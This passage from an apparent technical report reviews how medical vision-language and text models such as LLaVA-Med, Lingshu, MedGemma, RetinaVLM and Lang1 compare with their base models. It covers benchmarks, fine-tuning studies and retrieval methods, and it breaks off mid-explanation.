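*LLaVA-Med* (2023) presented one of the first medical models of this kind, and according to its subtitle, training took one day. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes the two stages of that training. The first used 600,000 captioned figures from biomedical articles to train only the connector. The second used 60,000 images with questions and answers to train the connector and the language model.

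A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those questions and answers from the figure captions, without the images, so the questions could not cover visible findings that the captions left out. *LLaVA-Med* acknowledges that its model invents findings and reasons poorly.

Two years later, Xu and colleagues built Lingshu with different data and training. They started from Qwen2.5-VL and combined 3.75 million existing medical samples with 1.30 million synthetic ones. To produce about 100,000 of the synthetic captions, they gave GPT-4o the image itself, often with the diseased region outlined, along with the diagnosis and instructions based on what doctors look for.

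They then trained in three stages:

1. The encoder and connector learned from short captions while the language model stayed unchanged, because crude captions might have harmed its writing.
2. The whole model learned from longer and more detailed captions, mixed with general images.
3. The whole model learned from questions, reports, conversations and medical text.

The 7-billion-parameter Lingshu averaged 61.8% on seven medical image tests, compared with 52.0% for its base model. Most of the gain came from three tests. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on SLAKE, from 44% to 62% on PathVQA (questions about pathology images), and from 64% to 83% on OmniMedVQA (many kinds of scan). On the image part of MedXpertQA, it rose only from 22.3% to 26.7%.

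To find out which data mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the third stage with parts of the data removed. Without the 2.7 million medical image samples, scores on SLAKE and PathVQA fell almost to the base model's level, but the MedXpertQA score fell by only 1.1 points. Removing 173,000 samples of medical text lowered the MedXpertQA score by 2.7 points. The test consists of image questions, but the text helped more than the much larger set of image data, so a better score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that the model reads images better.

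Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 100,000 examples, and the average fell from 61.8% to 61.5%. They suspect that it improved the model's written reasoning but not its perception. The result doesn't contradict Google's preference for reinforcement learning, because Google compared it with supervised fine-tuning, while Xu and colleagues added it after supervised fine-tuning.

### What Google reports for MedGemma

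Google's summary of MedGemma's results lists three gains over Gemma 3 on data from outside MedGemma's training sources: 2.6–10% on medical image questions, 15.5–18.1% on chest X-ray findings, and 10.8% on simulated consultations. These figures are percentage points, not relative improvements, and the summary mislabels the first range.

The 2.6–10% range matches the text-only part of MedXpertQA. There the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 11.6% to 14.2%, a gain of 2.6 points, and the 27-billion-parameter model, which can't process images, rose from 15.7% to 25.7%, a gain of 10 points. On the image part, where random guessing scores 20%, the 4-billion-parameter model rose only from 22.3% to 24.4%. With 2,000 questions, that 2.1-point difference could be due to chance. A summary of *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026),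 the version published in *Nature Medicine*, repeats the error of describing the 2.6–10% as a gain on image questions.

The X-ray figures are correct, but they are F1 scores averaged over several findings, not accuracies. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter models. "New source" means Google used no data from that collection to develop MedGemma.

| Test | New source? | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gain in points |
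|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert (F1) | Yes | 32.6 | 48.1 | 15.5 |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 (F1) | Yes | 32.0 | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| MedXpertQA, image part (accuracy) | Yes | 22.3 | 24.4 | 2.1 |
| Skin photographs (accuracy) | No | 52.5 | 71.8 | 19.3 |
| Microscope patches (accuracy) | No | 37.1 | 69.8 | 32.7 |
| Retinal photographs (accuracy) | No | 14.4 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| MedQA, text-only (accuracy) | No | 50.7 | 64.4 | 13.7 |

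The X-ray scores rose by about half. These are the most encouraging results, because the model had to recognize findings on X-rays from collections it hadn't trained on. It also did better on them than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0 and 39.2. But with an F1 of about 50, the model still makes many errors.

The largest gains came on tests that resemble the training data, and these gains are harder to interpret. On the retinal test, models choose among five stages of diabetic eye disease, so Gemma 3's 14.4% was below the 20% expected from guessing at random. If most patients in the set have healthy eyes, a model could improve a lot just by learning to answer "none" more often.

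Developers can also train MedGemma further for a single task. Google did this with SIIM-ACR, the collapsed-lung dataset that Kale and Bajwa used. F1 rose from 59.7 to 71.5. Accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%, but it is not very informative when a finding is rare.

Google's summary prominently reports that further training cut errors by 50% on questions about health records, a text-only task. That reduction is relative to the original error rate, which fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 86.3% to 93.6%.

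### The uneven gains of MedGemma 1.5

In January 2026, Google released MedGemma 1.5, a 4-billion-parameter model that also accepts CT and MRI volumes as a series of up to 85 slices. In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) give the scores behind each gain, confirming that these gains are also in percentage points. They compare the new model with the first MedGemma, not Gemma 3. The table uses the more exact scores in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), except for the single-image average, which comes from Golden and Mahvar.

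| Task | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating anatomy on chest X-rays (overlap of boxes) | 3.1 | 38.0 | +34.9 |
| Questions about health records, text-only (accuracy) | 67.6 | 89.6 | +22.0 |
| Findings on MRI (accuracy) | 51.3 | 64.7 | +13.4 |
| Single images, average of seven scores | 59 | 62 | +3 |
| Findings on CT (accuracy) | 58.2 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
| PubMedQA, text-only (accuracy) | 73.4 | 67.6 | −5.8 |
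| SLAKE (word overlap with the reference answer) | 72.3 | 59.8 | −12.5 |

The report's summary gives the MRI gain as 11%, but its table shows 13.4 points. Golden and Mahvar's figure of 14% comes from the rounded scores.

The two largest gains came on tasks for which Google had added training data from the same collection as the test. The first MedGemma of this size had not trained on either task, so its low scores are a poor baseline for judging what medical training can do. Google also added 282,963 CT examples, but accuracy on CT rose by only 3 points. The CT and MRI tests both use yes/no questions with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50%. The first MedGemma scored barely above that on MRI, and the new one scores only 11 points above it on CT.

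The 3-point gain in the single-image average is similarly uneven. Almost all of it comes from two of the seven scores, those for retinal photographs (up from 64.9% to 76.8%) and for the wording of chest X-ray reports. The other five changed by an average of about 0.2 points.

The large drop on SLAKE may partly reflect wording, since the test counts words shared with a reference answer. Google also changed the prompts between versions, which it says sometimes affected scores significantly.

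The gains on new sources are larger than this list shows. Accuracy on MedXpertQA rose from 18.8% to 26.4% across text and image questions combined, but only from 14.2% to 16.4% on the text questions alone. If Google tested the text questions the same way both times, accuracy on the image questions must have risen from 24% to about 39%. On CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans that Google didn't use in training, F1 rose from 23.5 to 26.9. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 8.5.

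Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). It was trained to process health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small model scores 82.3% on the text-only MedQA benchmark, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor.

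MedGemma 2 has a newer base, Gemma 4, so that 13-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. A better base can account for much of a gain like this. Qwen3-VL 4B, a general-purpose model that came out about half a year after Gemma 3, scored 76.8% on MedQA in Google's tests, well above MedGemma 1.5. Separating the two effects would require comparing MedGemma 2 with the Gemma 4 model it was built from.

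### Does fine-tuning add facts?

Experiments with text-only language models give reasons to doubt that fine-tuning stores missing facts in a form the model can use, at least when those facts are new to the model. The case for fine-tuning depends on the assumption that it does.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions from its weights alone, and varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with what it had already learned. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. The paper concludes that models get most of their facts from their original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

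Training on new facts can also make a model forget old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model learned facts about one set of individuals and then trained on facts about new individuals. Its accuracy on the first set dropped quickly, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing the old facts into the new training prevented only part of the loss. Keeping general data in the training mix, as Google does, may therefore preserve only part of what a model already knows.

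*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that the damage depends on how closely the new material resembles the old. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It made no such mistakes when the invented place was named with a code, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If the same is true of medical facts, revised guidelines would be a difficult case. The 2023 rules on collapsed lungs use nearly the same words as the older ones, so teaching a model the new rules might disturb what it has learned about related conditions, though none of these studies tested this.

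The same paper offers self-distillation as a partial solution. The model's own earlier outputs guide the training, which discourages the model from changing what it already does well. It learned the new facts this way with much less damage to the old ones. Freezing some of the weights also protected the old facts, but the model then failed to retain the new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can add facts, but it does so slowly and damages old ones.

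MedGemma's improvement on MedQA fits the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing knowledge. The 27-billion-parameter text-only model received only post-training, on about 400,000 questions, and its score rose from 74.9% to 87.7%. Google also describes post-training as bringing out knowledge from the original training. But the teacher model's answers could also have supplied facts that Gemma 3 lacked, and MedGemma's score benefits from extra computation at answer time. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to check before post-training whether Gemma 3 could state each fact when asked in several ways.

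These studies have little bearing on recognition, because a model learns to recognize a collapsed lung from thousands of varied images, not from one sentence. But the same question arises for images, and MedGemma offers some evidence. Google kept the vision encoder unchanged when it made MedGemma 1.5, yet accuracy on retinal photographs rose by 12 points. Unless the new prompts explain the gain, the encoder was already capturing useful details that the language model had not been using.

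MedGemma's F1 was only 32.8 on a set of microscope patches that was new to it, even though its encoder had trained on more than 32 million such patches. One pass of further fine-tuning raised the F1 to 94.5. The encoder could already distinguish tissue types well on another set of patches (AUC 0.93), so much of this gain probably came from learning which answer goes with which pattern. But when the encoder misses the details, developers have to retrain it, as Zhu and colleagues did successfully for children's chest X-rays.

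## Whether medical models beat their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on the gains that developers report for medical models. It compares seven text-only medical models and two medical vision-language models with the general-purpose models they came from, on 13 sets of text questions and 8 sets of image questions. With three solved examples in the prompt, the text-only medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Neither of the vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, consistently beat its base model.

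### What makes a comparison fair

Jeong and colleagues compared each medical model only with its own base model. A medical model can beat an unrelated general-purpose model just by being larger or newer. On a Korean licensing exam, for example, the medical model Lingshu-32B scored almost 20 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 3 points more than its actual base, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so the medical training added at most 3 points.

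They also chose prompts separately for each model, because a wording that suits one model can make another perform worse. For most models, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of solved examples, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions.

Finally, they checked whether each difference could be due to chance. Suppose a medical model gets 62 of 100 questions right and its base model gets 58. On 17 questions only the medical model is right, and on 13 only the base model is:

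difference = (17 − 13) / 100 = 4 points

Software then draws 100 questions at random from the same test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about −7 to +15 points. That range includes zero, so the comparison counts as a tie.

These precautions changed the conclusion. With them, the text-only medical models won 9.4% of comparisons when the prompt contained no solved examples. When the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%. For the vision-language models, it rose from 6.3% to 62.5%, or from 1 to 10 of 16 comparisons. A developer could produce such a result unintentionally by tuning prompts for a new model and reusing them for the old one.

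The 2024 study's image results are weak evidence that medical training had no effect, because five of its eight image sets have only 25 questions each, and on a set that small a lead of 20 points can still count as a tie. Many of the text models' losses may also reflect the form of their answers more than their knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to the answer letters, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%. Wins stayed at about 11%, though, so correcting the format did not strengthen the case that medical training helped.

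*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested whether medical models did better at tasks closer to hospital work, using text questions based on real clinical notes. Given three solved examples, medical models beat their base models in 26.7% of these comparisons and lost in 56.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test, to see whether medical training gave a better starting point. Medical training improved results on text-only exam questions by an average of 1.6%, but it didn't help on clinical notes, and the vision-language models gained little or nothing from it.

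The follow-up also looked at how developers had tested nine medical models or model versions. They had compared six of the nine with their base models, but had not tested whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

These medical models are all old, and the two that accept images date from 2023. The newer MedGemma and Lingshu were trained on more varied images, so the results for LLaVA-Med may not apply to them.

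### MedGemma and Gemma on four diagnoses

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, from April 2026, compares the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with Gemma 3, and LLaVA-Med with LLaVA. The second pair is less closely matched, because the researchers used version 1.5 of LLaVA-Med and version 1.6 of LLaVA. All four models answered questions about brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in magnified skin photographs and breast cancer in microscope images. Each diagnosis had 100 images, half of them showing the disease. The researchers asked about every image in six ways, each with and without an instruction to answer in one word, which gave 19,200 answers.

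MedGemma beat its base model, Gemma, on brain tumours, with an average F1 of 83 against 70. On breast cancer it scored only 38, lower than Gemma, even though its encoder was trained extensively on patches of microscope images. LLaVA-Med did far worse than its base model, LLaVA, on brain tumours (25 against 66). The researchers conclude that medical fine-tuning gave no consistent advantage.

The pneumonia results show how much the wording matters. The table gives percentages of the 100 X-rays, based on one-word answers. MedGemma refused to answer at most 1% of the time.

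| Question | Gemma 3, correct | Gemma 3, refused | MedGemma, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 56 | 6 | 56 |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 52 | 1 | 75 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 0 | 70 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 10 | 68 |
| Does it contain pneumonia? (with a list of signs) | 41 | 45 | 76 |
| Does it contain pneumonia? | 15 | 84 | 72 |

A tester would report a tie with the first wording and a 57-point gain from medical training with the last, though most of that gap comes from Gemma's refusals.

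Reversing the two answer options raised MedGemma's accuracy on the same X-rays from 56% to 75%. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it found 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false positives in either. The model's output must therefore depend heavily on where the word "pneumonia" appears.

Still, these results favor MedGemma more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. If each model gets its best wording, as Jeong and colleagues recommend, MedGemma leads in accuracy by 76% to 56%. That gap is probably too large to be chance, even with only 100 images and with the best wording picked on those same images. The gap in average F1 is much smaller, 59 to about 54, but a model that always answers "yes" on a balanced set gets an F1 of 67, so Gemma could get a respectable F1 while its accuracy stayed near chance. The X-rays came from CheXpert,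 which Google didn't use to develop MedGemma, so this is some evidence that its gain on chest X-rays carries over to new patients.

LLaVA-Med shows no such gain. It was right on exactly 50% of the X-rays with each of the six question wordings. Its F1 scores imply that it answered "no pneumonia" to every question with lettered options and "pneumonia" or "abnormal" to every other question.

The researchers also tested whether short questions might fail to bring out knowledge that the models have. They had each model describe the image freely and gave only the description to GPT-5.1, which made the diagnosis. This raised MedGemma's F1 from 83 to 84 on brain tumours and from 59 to 64 on pneumonia, while performance on breast cancer stayed near chance. The largest gain they reported was Gemma's on skin cancer, from 42 to 65, which is still below the score for always answering "yes". On pneumonia,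 Gemma's descriptions led to an F1 of 65, so they were about as useful as MedGemma's.

### The Korean licensing exam

A licensing exam in another language tests whether medical training carries over to new wordings on a larger scale. Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *KorMedMCQA-V*, collected 1,534 questions with images from Korea's exams for doctors between 2012 and 2023. Each has five options, and always choosing the most common answer scores 22.4%. Among the 51 models they tested were several medical models and their bases:

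| Base model | Accuracy (%) | Medical model | Accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.6 | Lingshu-7B | 46.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.0 | Lingshu-32B | 66.1 | +3.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.3 | MedGemma 4B | 34.4 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.3 | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.4 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.3 | MedGemma 27B | 56.8 | −0.5 |

Choi and colleagues used the same prompt template for every model and didn't report whether the differences were statistically significant. With this many questions, a gain of 3 points is close to what chance can produce, but a gain of 10 points is well above that.

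MedGemma 1.5 therefore improved on its base, but the gain may not come from medical knowledge. Choi and colleagues also tested two versions of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B. The ordinary version got 45.7% right, and the version trained to reason at length got 65.9%. If Google's new recipe made MedGemma 1.5 better at reasoning through exam questions, that alone could account for a gain of 10 points. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B, which had no special medical training, also scored slightly higher than MedGemma 1.5.

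A medical model can also get better at recognizing findings in images without scoring higher on exams, so a comparison based only on exams can miss the improvement. Lingshu-7B's clearest improvement was in Kale and Bajwa's audit, where it found most of the collapsed lungs that its base model missed. But on the Korean questions with X-rays, it scored 44.8%, compared with 46.9% for its base. Each exam question covers a whole patient and gives five options, so a model can use the text to answer, and reading X-rays better may add little. Lingshu's medical training may also have been too different from the language of Korean exams to help, as Choi and colleagues suggest for the smaller model.

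The best medical model, Lingshu-32B, scored 17.6 points below the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.9%. The exams are public and older than these models, so leaked questions may have raised some scores, but a user would have little reason to choose a medical model for exam-style questions.

### Fine-tuning the general-purpose model instead

A hospital with its own labelled images can also fine-tune a general-purpose model instead of using a medical one. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on 12 public datasets, six of which contain questions about images. It compares general-purpose and medical models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, using a statistical model to account for differences in dataset difficulty.

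Without further training, the general-purpose models were on average 7 points less accurate than the medical models on image questions, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 12 points. The gap was clearest for LLaVA and Qwen.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the connector and some LoRA matrices in the general-purpose models. On image types the medical models had trained on, the fine-tuned general-purpose models scored an average of 9 points higher than the medical models as released. In the Gemma family, the two scored about the same.

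Comparing a fine-tuned model with one used as released is relevant for a hospital, but it isn't a fair test of medical training, because only the fine-tuned model was trained on the target dataset. Zhong and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned both kinds of model on datasets with rare or mixed image types, which the medical models' training had mostly not covered. The general-purpose models were 6 points ahead, with a range from 0 to 11. Earlier medical training may have made the models slightly worse at learning unfamiliar images, but the effect could be close to zero.

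Results for vision encoders were similar. Without training on the target dataset, general-purpose encoders had an average AUC of 0.504 on CheXpert chest X-rays, about chance. Training a simple classifier on their output raised the average to 0.845, close to the best medical encoder. The general-purpose encoders were already capturing much of the relevant detail, and the classifier learned which patterns go with which disease.

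"Light" fine-tuning changes few of a model's weights, but it can still use a lot of data. CheXpert has 223,414 training images, which few hospitals could match, and Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how many labelled images a general-purpose model needs to catch up. They also tested each model on questions from the same dataset it had just trained on. A model can learn a dataset's answer patterns this way, as the text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions did. The results show that fine-tuning on a hospital's own task can replace broad medical training for that task, but they don't show whether the fine-tuned model would work at another hospital.

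### Questions with false premises

In ordinary use, a question can contain a mistake. A doctor might ask how large a collapsed lung is when the X-ray shows none. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested 10 models on 1,000 image questions, three quarters of which contain a trap. These questions come with the wrong type of image, assume something false, or openly suggest a wrong finding. The table gives accuracy in percent.

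| Model | Ordinary question | Wrong type of image | False premise | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |

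Cao and Peng conclude that medical models do worse than general-purpose models of the same size, and describe "an illusion of progress". Their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because they compare MedGemma-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and unrelated model, and didn't test Gemma 3, MedGemma's base model. Gemma 3 might do just as badly on questions with false premises. Qwen2-VL-7B, an older general-purpose model, also got only 20% of these questions right, so the weakness isn't limited to medical models.

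The LLaVA comparison is closer to fair, though Jeong and colleagues note that LLaVA-Med's developers started from the first version of LLaVA, not LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-Med failed all 250 questions with a false premise, while LLaVA-1.5 got about half right. Training could plausibly cause this if nearly all the questions in a medical training set rest on true premises, because the model would get little practice at rejecting false ones.

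*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) reports a related weakness in four medical models, including LLaVA-Med. The models had to choose between an image's true caption and a copy with one medical term swapped at random, such as "arteriography" for "plain x-ray". Most of the false captions make no medical sense, but none of the models rejected them as reliably as the researchers expected. This test didn't include base models either, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the problem.

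### A specialist model for retinal scans

The most convincing success with images comes from a much narrower model, RetinaVLM. Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, built it for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The researchers connected a vision encoder already trained on such scans to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model. They left both unchanged and trained only the connector, in two stages.

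The first stage used 41,926 scans with tables of basic information, such as which signs of disease were visible. Another language model turned the tables into about 409,000 questions and answers. Training on these produced an intermediate model, RetinaVLM-Base.

For the second stage, two eye doctors wrote full reports on 330 scans. The reports described the size, type and location of the signs and linked them to the stage of the disease and the urgency of treatment. The language model turned each report into about 216 questions and answers, and training on these produced RetinaVLM-Specialist.

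The researchers tested the models on 276 scans from patients who weren't in the training data. Each model had to write a report and assign one of six disease stages. RetinaVLM-Base scored an F1 of 33, GPT-4o scored 29, and RetinaVLM-Specialist scored 63. Junior eye doctors scored 78.

Llama 3 can't process images, so RetinaVLM has no base model in the usual sense. But RetinaVLM-Base and RetinaVLM-Specialist have the same encoder and language model, so the difference between them must come from the second stage of training. Part of the gain comes from format, because many of RetinaVLM-Base's reports didn't end with one of the six disease stages, while all of RetinaVLM-Specialist's did. Much of the rest may come from learning to interpret signs in combination. RetinaVLM-Specialist was far better than GPT-4o at staging the disease, but only about as good overall at detecting ten individual signs.

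RetinaVLM-Specialist also worked on another 95 patients, referred to the hospital mostly by opticians for suspected disease in need of urgent treatment. It identified 23 of the 29 who did need urgent treatment. Of the patients it marked as urgent, 42.5% weren't, compared with 69.5% of the original referrals. Eye doctors identified only 20 of the 29, but just 9.1% of the patients they marked as urgent weren't.

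These patients came to the same hospital as those in the training data, and the scans came from one manufacturer's machines. RetinaVLM was also trained on only one disease, and it attributed all fluid in the retina to macular degeneration, even in a few patients whose scans pointed to diabetic eye disease or other conditions. It also handled new wordings poorly, and the researchers needed a lot of trial and error to find instructions that made it choose from the options provided.

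### A hospital's own notes

The other strong result comes from text-only models. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Lang1, a family of language models developed at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They trained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the hospitals' records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. Its results are therefore evidence about medical data more than about fine-tuning an existing model, which is the usual way to make a medical model.

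The Lang1 study tested models on five predictions from patient notes: whether the patient would die in hospital, return within 30 days, stay for a long time, have certain other illnesses, or have an insurance claim denied. The test notes dated from 2024, later than all the training data. After fine-tuning on these tasks, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 averaged an AUC of 0.852. A general-purpose Llama model of the same size reached 0.724 after fine-tuning, and a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA reached 0.805. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 0.595.

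Before task-specific fine-tuning, Lang1's predictions were close to chance or worse, no matter how many hospital notes it had trained on. Training on the notes did make the later fine-tuning more effective, especially when there were few labelled examples.

Lang1 also performed well at another hospital. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on New York patients, then had it predict which patients at a Boston hospital would return. Its AUC was only about 0.01 lower than when they fine-tuned it on Boston patients. This is better evidence of transfer than most image studies offer.

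It is less clear that Lang1 has more medical knowledge. Whether an insurer will reject a claim depends on how a hospital writes its notes and how insurers respond, which no medical textbook covers. Large general-purpose models did well without fine-tuning on only one task, predicting death, where DeepSeek R1 had an AUC of 0.942. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because published medical literature already describes the warning signs.

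### Why some medical training works

Whether the training data are new to the model seems to matter most. Nearly all the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' 2024 study had learned from PubMed articles, which are often already in the collections used to train general-purpose models. Training on an article again can't add much. Hospital notes are private, so they are more likely to be new to the model. Jiang and colleagues tested this directly by comparing Lang1 with a Llama model that other developers had trained further on published biomedical text. Lang1 did better at every amount of fine-tuning data, by 17.9 points with 100 examples. The two models also differ in the rest of their training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but Lingshu's success with hospital X-rays also suggests that new data help.

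The retinal model's results suggest that expert data can matter more than a large quantity of data. Reports on 330 scans improved disease staging more than 409,000 automatically generated questions did. But the two datasets also differed in content. The automatic questions mostly covered whether a sign was present, while the expert data taught the model how signs determine the stage, which is what the test measured. A large automatic dataset that covered the same material might have worked as well.

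Both successes also involve narrow tasks that the developers trained for directly. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this task-specific training accounts for much of the benefit, since a general-purpose model trained on the same task often catches up with a medical one. But a model trained this way does only one job. RetinaVLM-Specialist is useful for a clinic that treats macular degeneration but unsafe as a general screening tool, because it can miss other eye diseases.

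The training recipe can affect scores even when the base model and its size stay the same, as with the two 4-billion-parameter MedGemma models on the Korean exam. Google changed both the data and the training between versions, so outsiders can't tell which change helped.

Model size doesn't predict whether medical training will help. Lingshu gained on the Korean exam at 32 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. MedGemma gained at 4 billion when trained with the newer recipe, but not at 27 billion. Enlarging Lang1 from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved its results very little. Size has a much clearer effect on the base models. Gemma 3 scored 23 points higher on the Korean exam at 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion, over twice the largest gain from medical training.

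The benefits of fine-tuning therefore carry over to new patients in some cases, mainly when the type of scan or note and the task stay the same. There is much less evidence that they carry over to new wordings. RetinaVLM was still sensitive to phrasing after training on hundreds of thousands of varied questions, so adding more paraphrases to the training data may not be enough. Until developers solve this, a hospital that tests a medical model with one carefully chosen prompt will learn little about how it performs when doctors type their own questions.

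## Retrieval from medical sources

Because retrieval only changes the prompt, a hospital can add a new guideline to its collection the day it comes out, without any training. In the simplest version, single-pass retrieval, a program searches the collection once using the user's question and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers.

### One question and three passages

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the sources into short passages, and an encoder trained for search turns each passage into a vector. The passages are short because a whole textbook would fill the prompt with irrelevant text. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) split 18 medical textbooks into about 126,000 passages averaging 182 tokens.

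When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector q too, and the software compares q with the vector p of every passage:

cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by their lengths makes the similarity depend only on their directions. For q = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

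Suppose a doctor asks, "Can a man with emphysema and a collapsed lung go home if his symptoms are mild?" The collection has three passages, with invented scores:

| Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A. Many patients with a collapsed lung and mild symptoms can go home with a follow-up appointment. | 0.84 |
| B. Emphysema destroys the lung's air sacs, and its early symptoms are often mild. | 0.77 |
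| C. In secondary pneumothorax, observation is rarely enough and most patients need a chest tube. | 0.71 |

If the program adds only the two highest-ranked passages to the prompt, the model gets the general rule and a description of emphysema, and it will probably recommend sending the man home. Passage C, the only one that changes the answer, ranks last because it shares few words and ideas with the question. Adding all three passages would fix this case, but in a real collection a longer list also brings in more irrelevant passages.

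An older search method called BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, rather than by cosine similarity. Xiong and colleagues got their best average score with GPT-3.5 by merging the rankings of four search programs.

### Past cases and their reports

When a question comes with a scan, a retrieval system can search for similar past cases. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for LLaVA-Med-1.5 in *RULE*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a scan and its report would get similar vectors. For a new X-ray, the system ranks the stored reports by their cosine similarity to the image, without needing a written description of it, and adds the highest-ranked ones to the prompt as references.

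They tested this with images, on yes/no questions that GPT-4 had written from the reports. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | Chest X-rays, IU-Xray | Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | Eye images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.2 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| With a tuned number of reports | 78.6 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| With fine-tuning as well | 87.8 | 83.9 | 87.1 |

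Plain retrieval improved scores slightly on two datasets but lowered them by 8 points on the third, a drop the researchers think happened because the reports were very long. Using separate validation questions to choose the number of reports removed this loss. The largest gains on X-rays came from the last step, which fine-tuned the model on questions it had answered correctly without a report but incorrectly with one in the prompt. The final scores therefore reflect both retrieval and fine-tuning.

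The same group extended the method to microscope images in *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which first classifies the type of image and then searches with an encoder trained for that type. It also cuts off the list of retrieved reports where similarity drops sharply. The paper reports an average improvement of 43.8%, but this combines a relative gain of 18.5% on questions with one of 69.1% on report writing, measured by word overlap. On questions, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 67.3% to 79.7%, or 12.4 points. However, LLaVA-Med reached 72.2% without retrieval when it always picked the most probable token, and the gain over that stronger baseline is only 7.5 points.

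In both systems, the search encoders learn which reports match an image, but not which reports help the model answer. *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models* (Mazor and Hope, 2026) trains the search to find reports that help. It uses two general-purpose models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B. The search covers figures from PubMed articles, other radiology images and hospital chest X-rays, each with its caption or report.

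They first fine-tuned the model to answer with a retrieved case in its prompt. Then they froze it and trained the search program. For each training question, they measured how probable the right answer became with each retrieved case, and they adjusted the search to rank the most helpful cases higher. At answer time, the model answers once for each case, and software combines the results:

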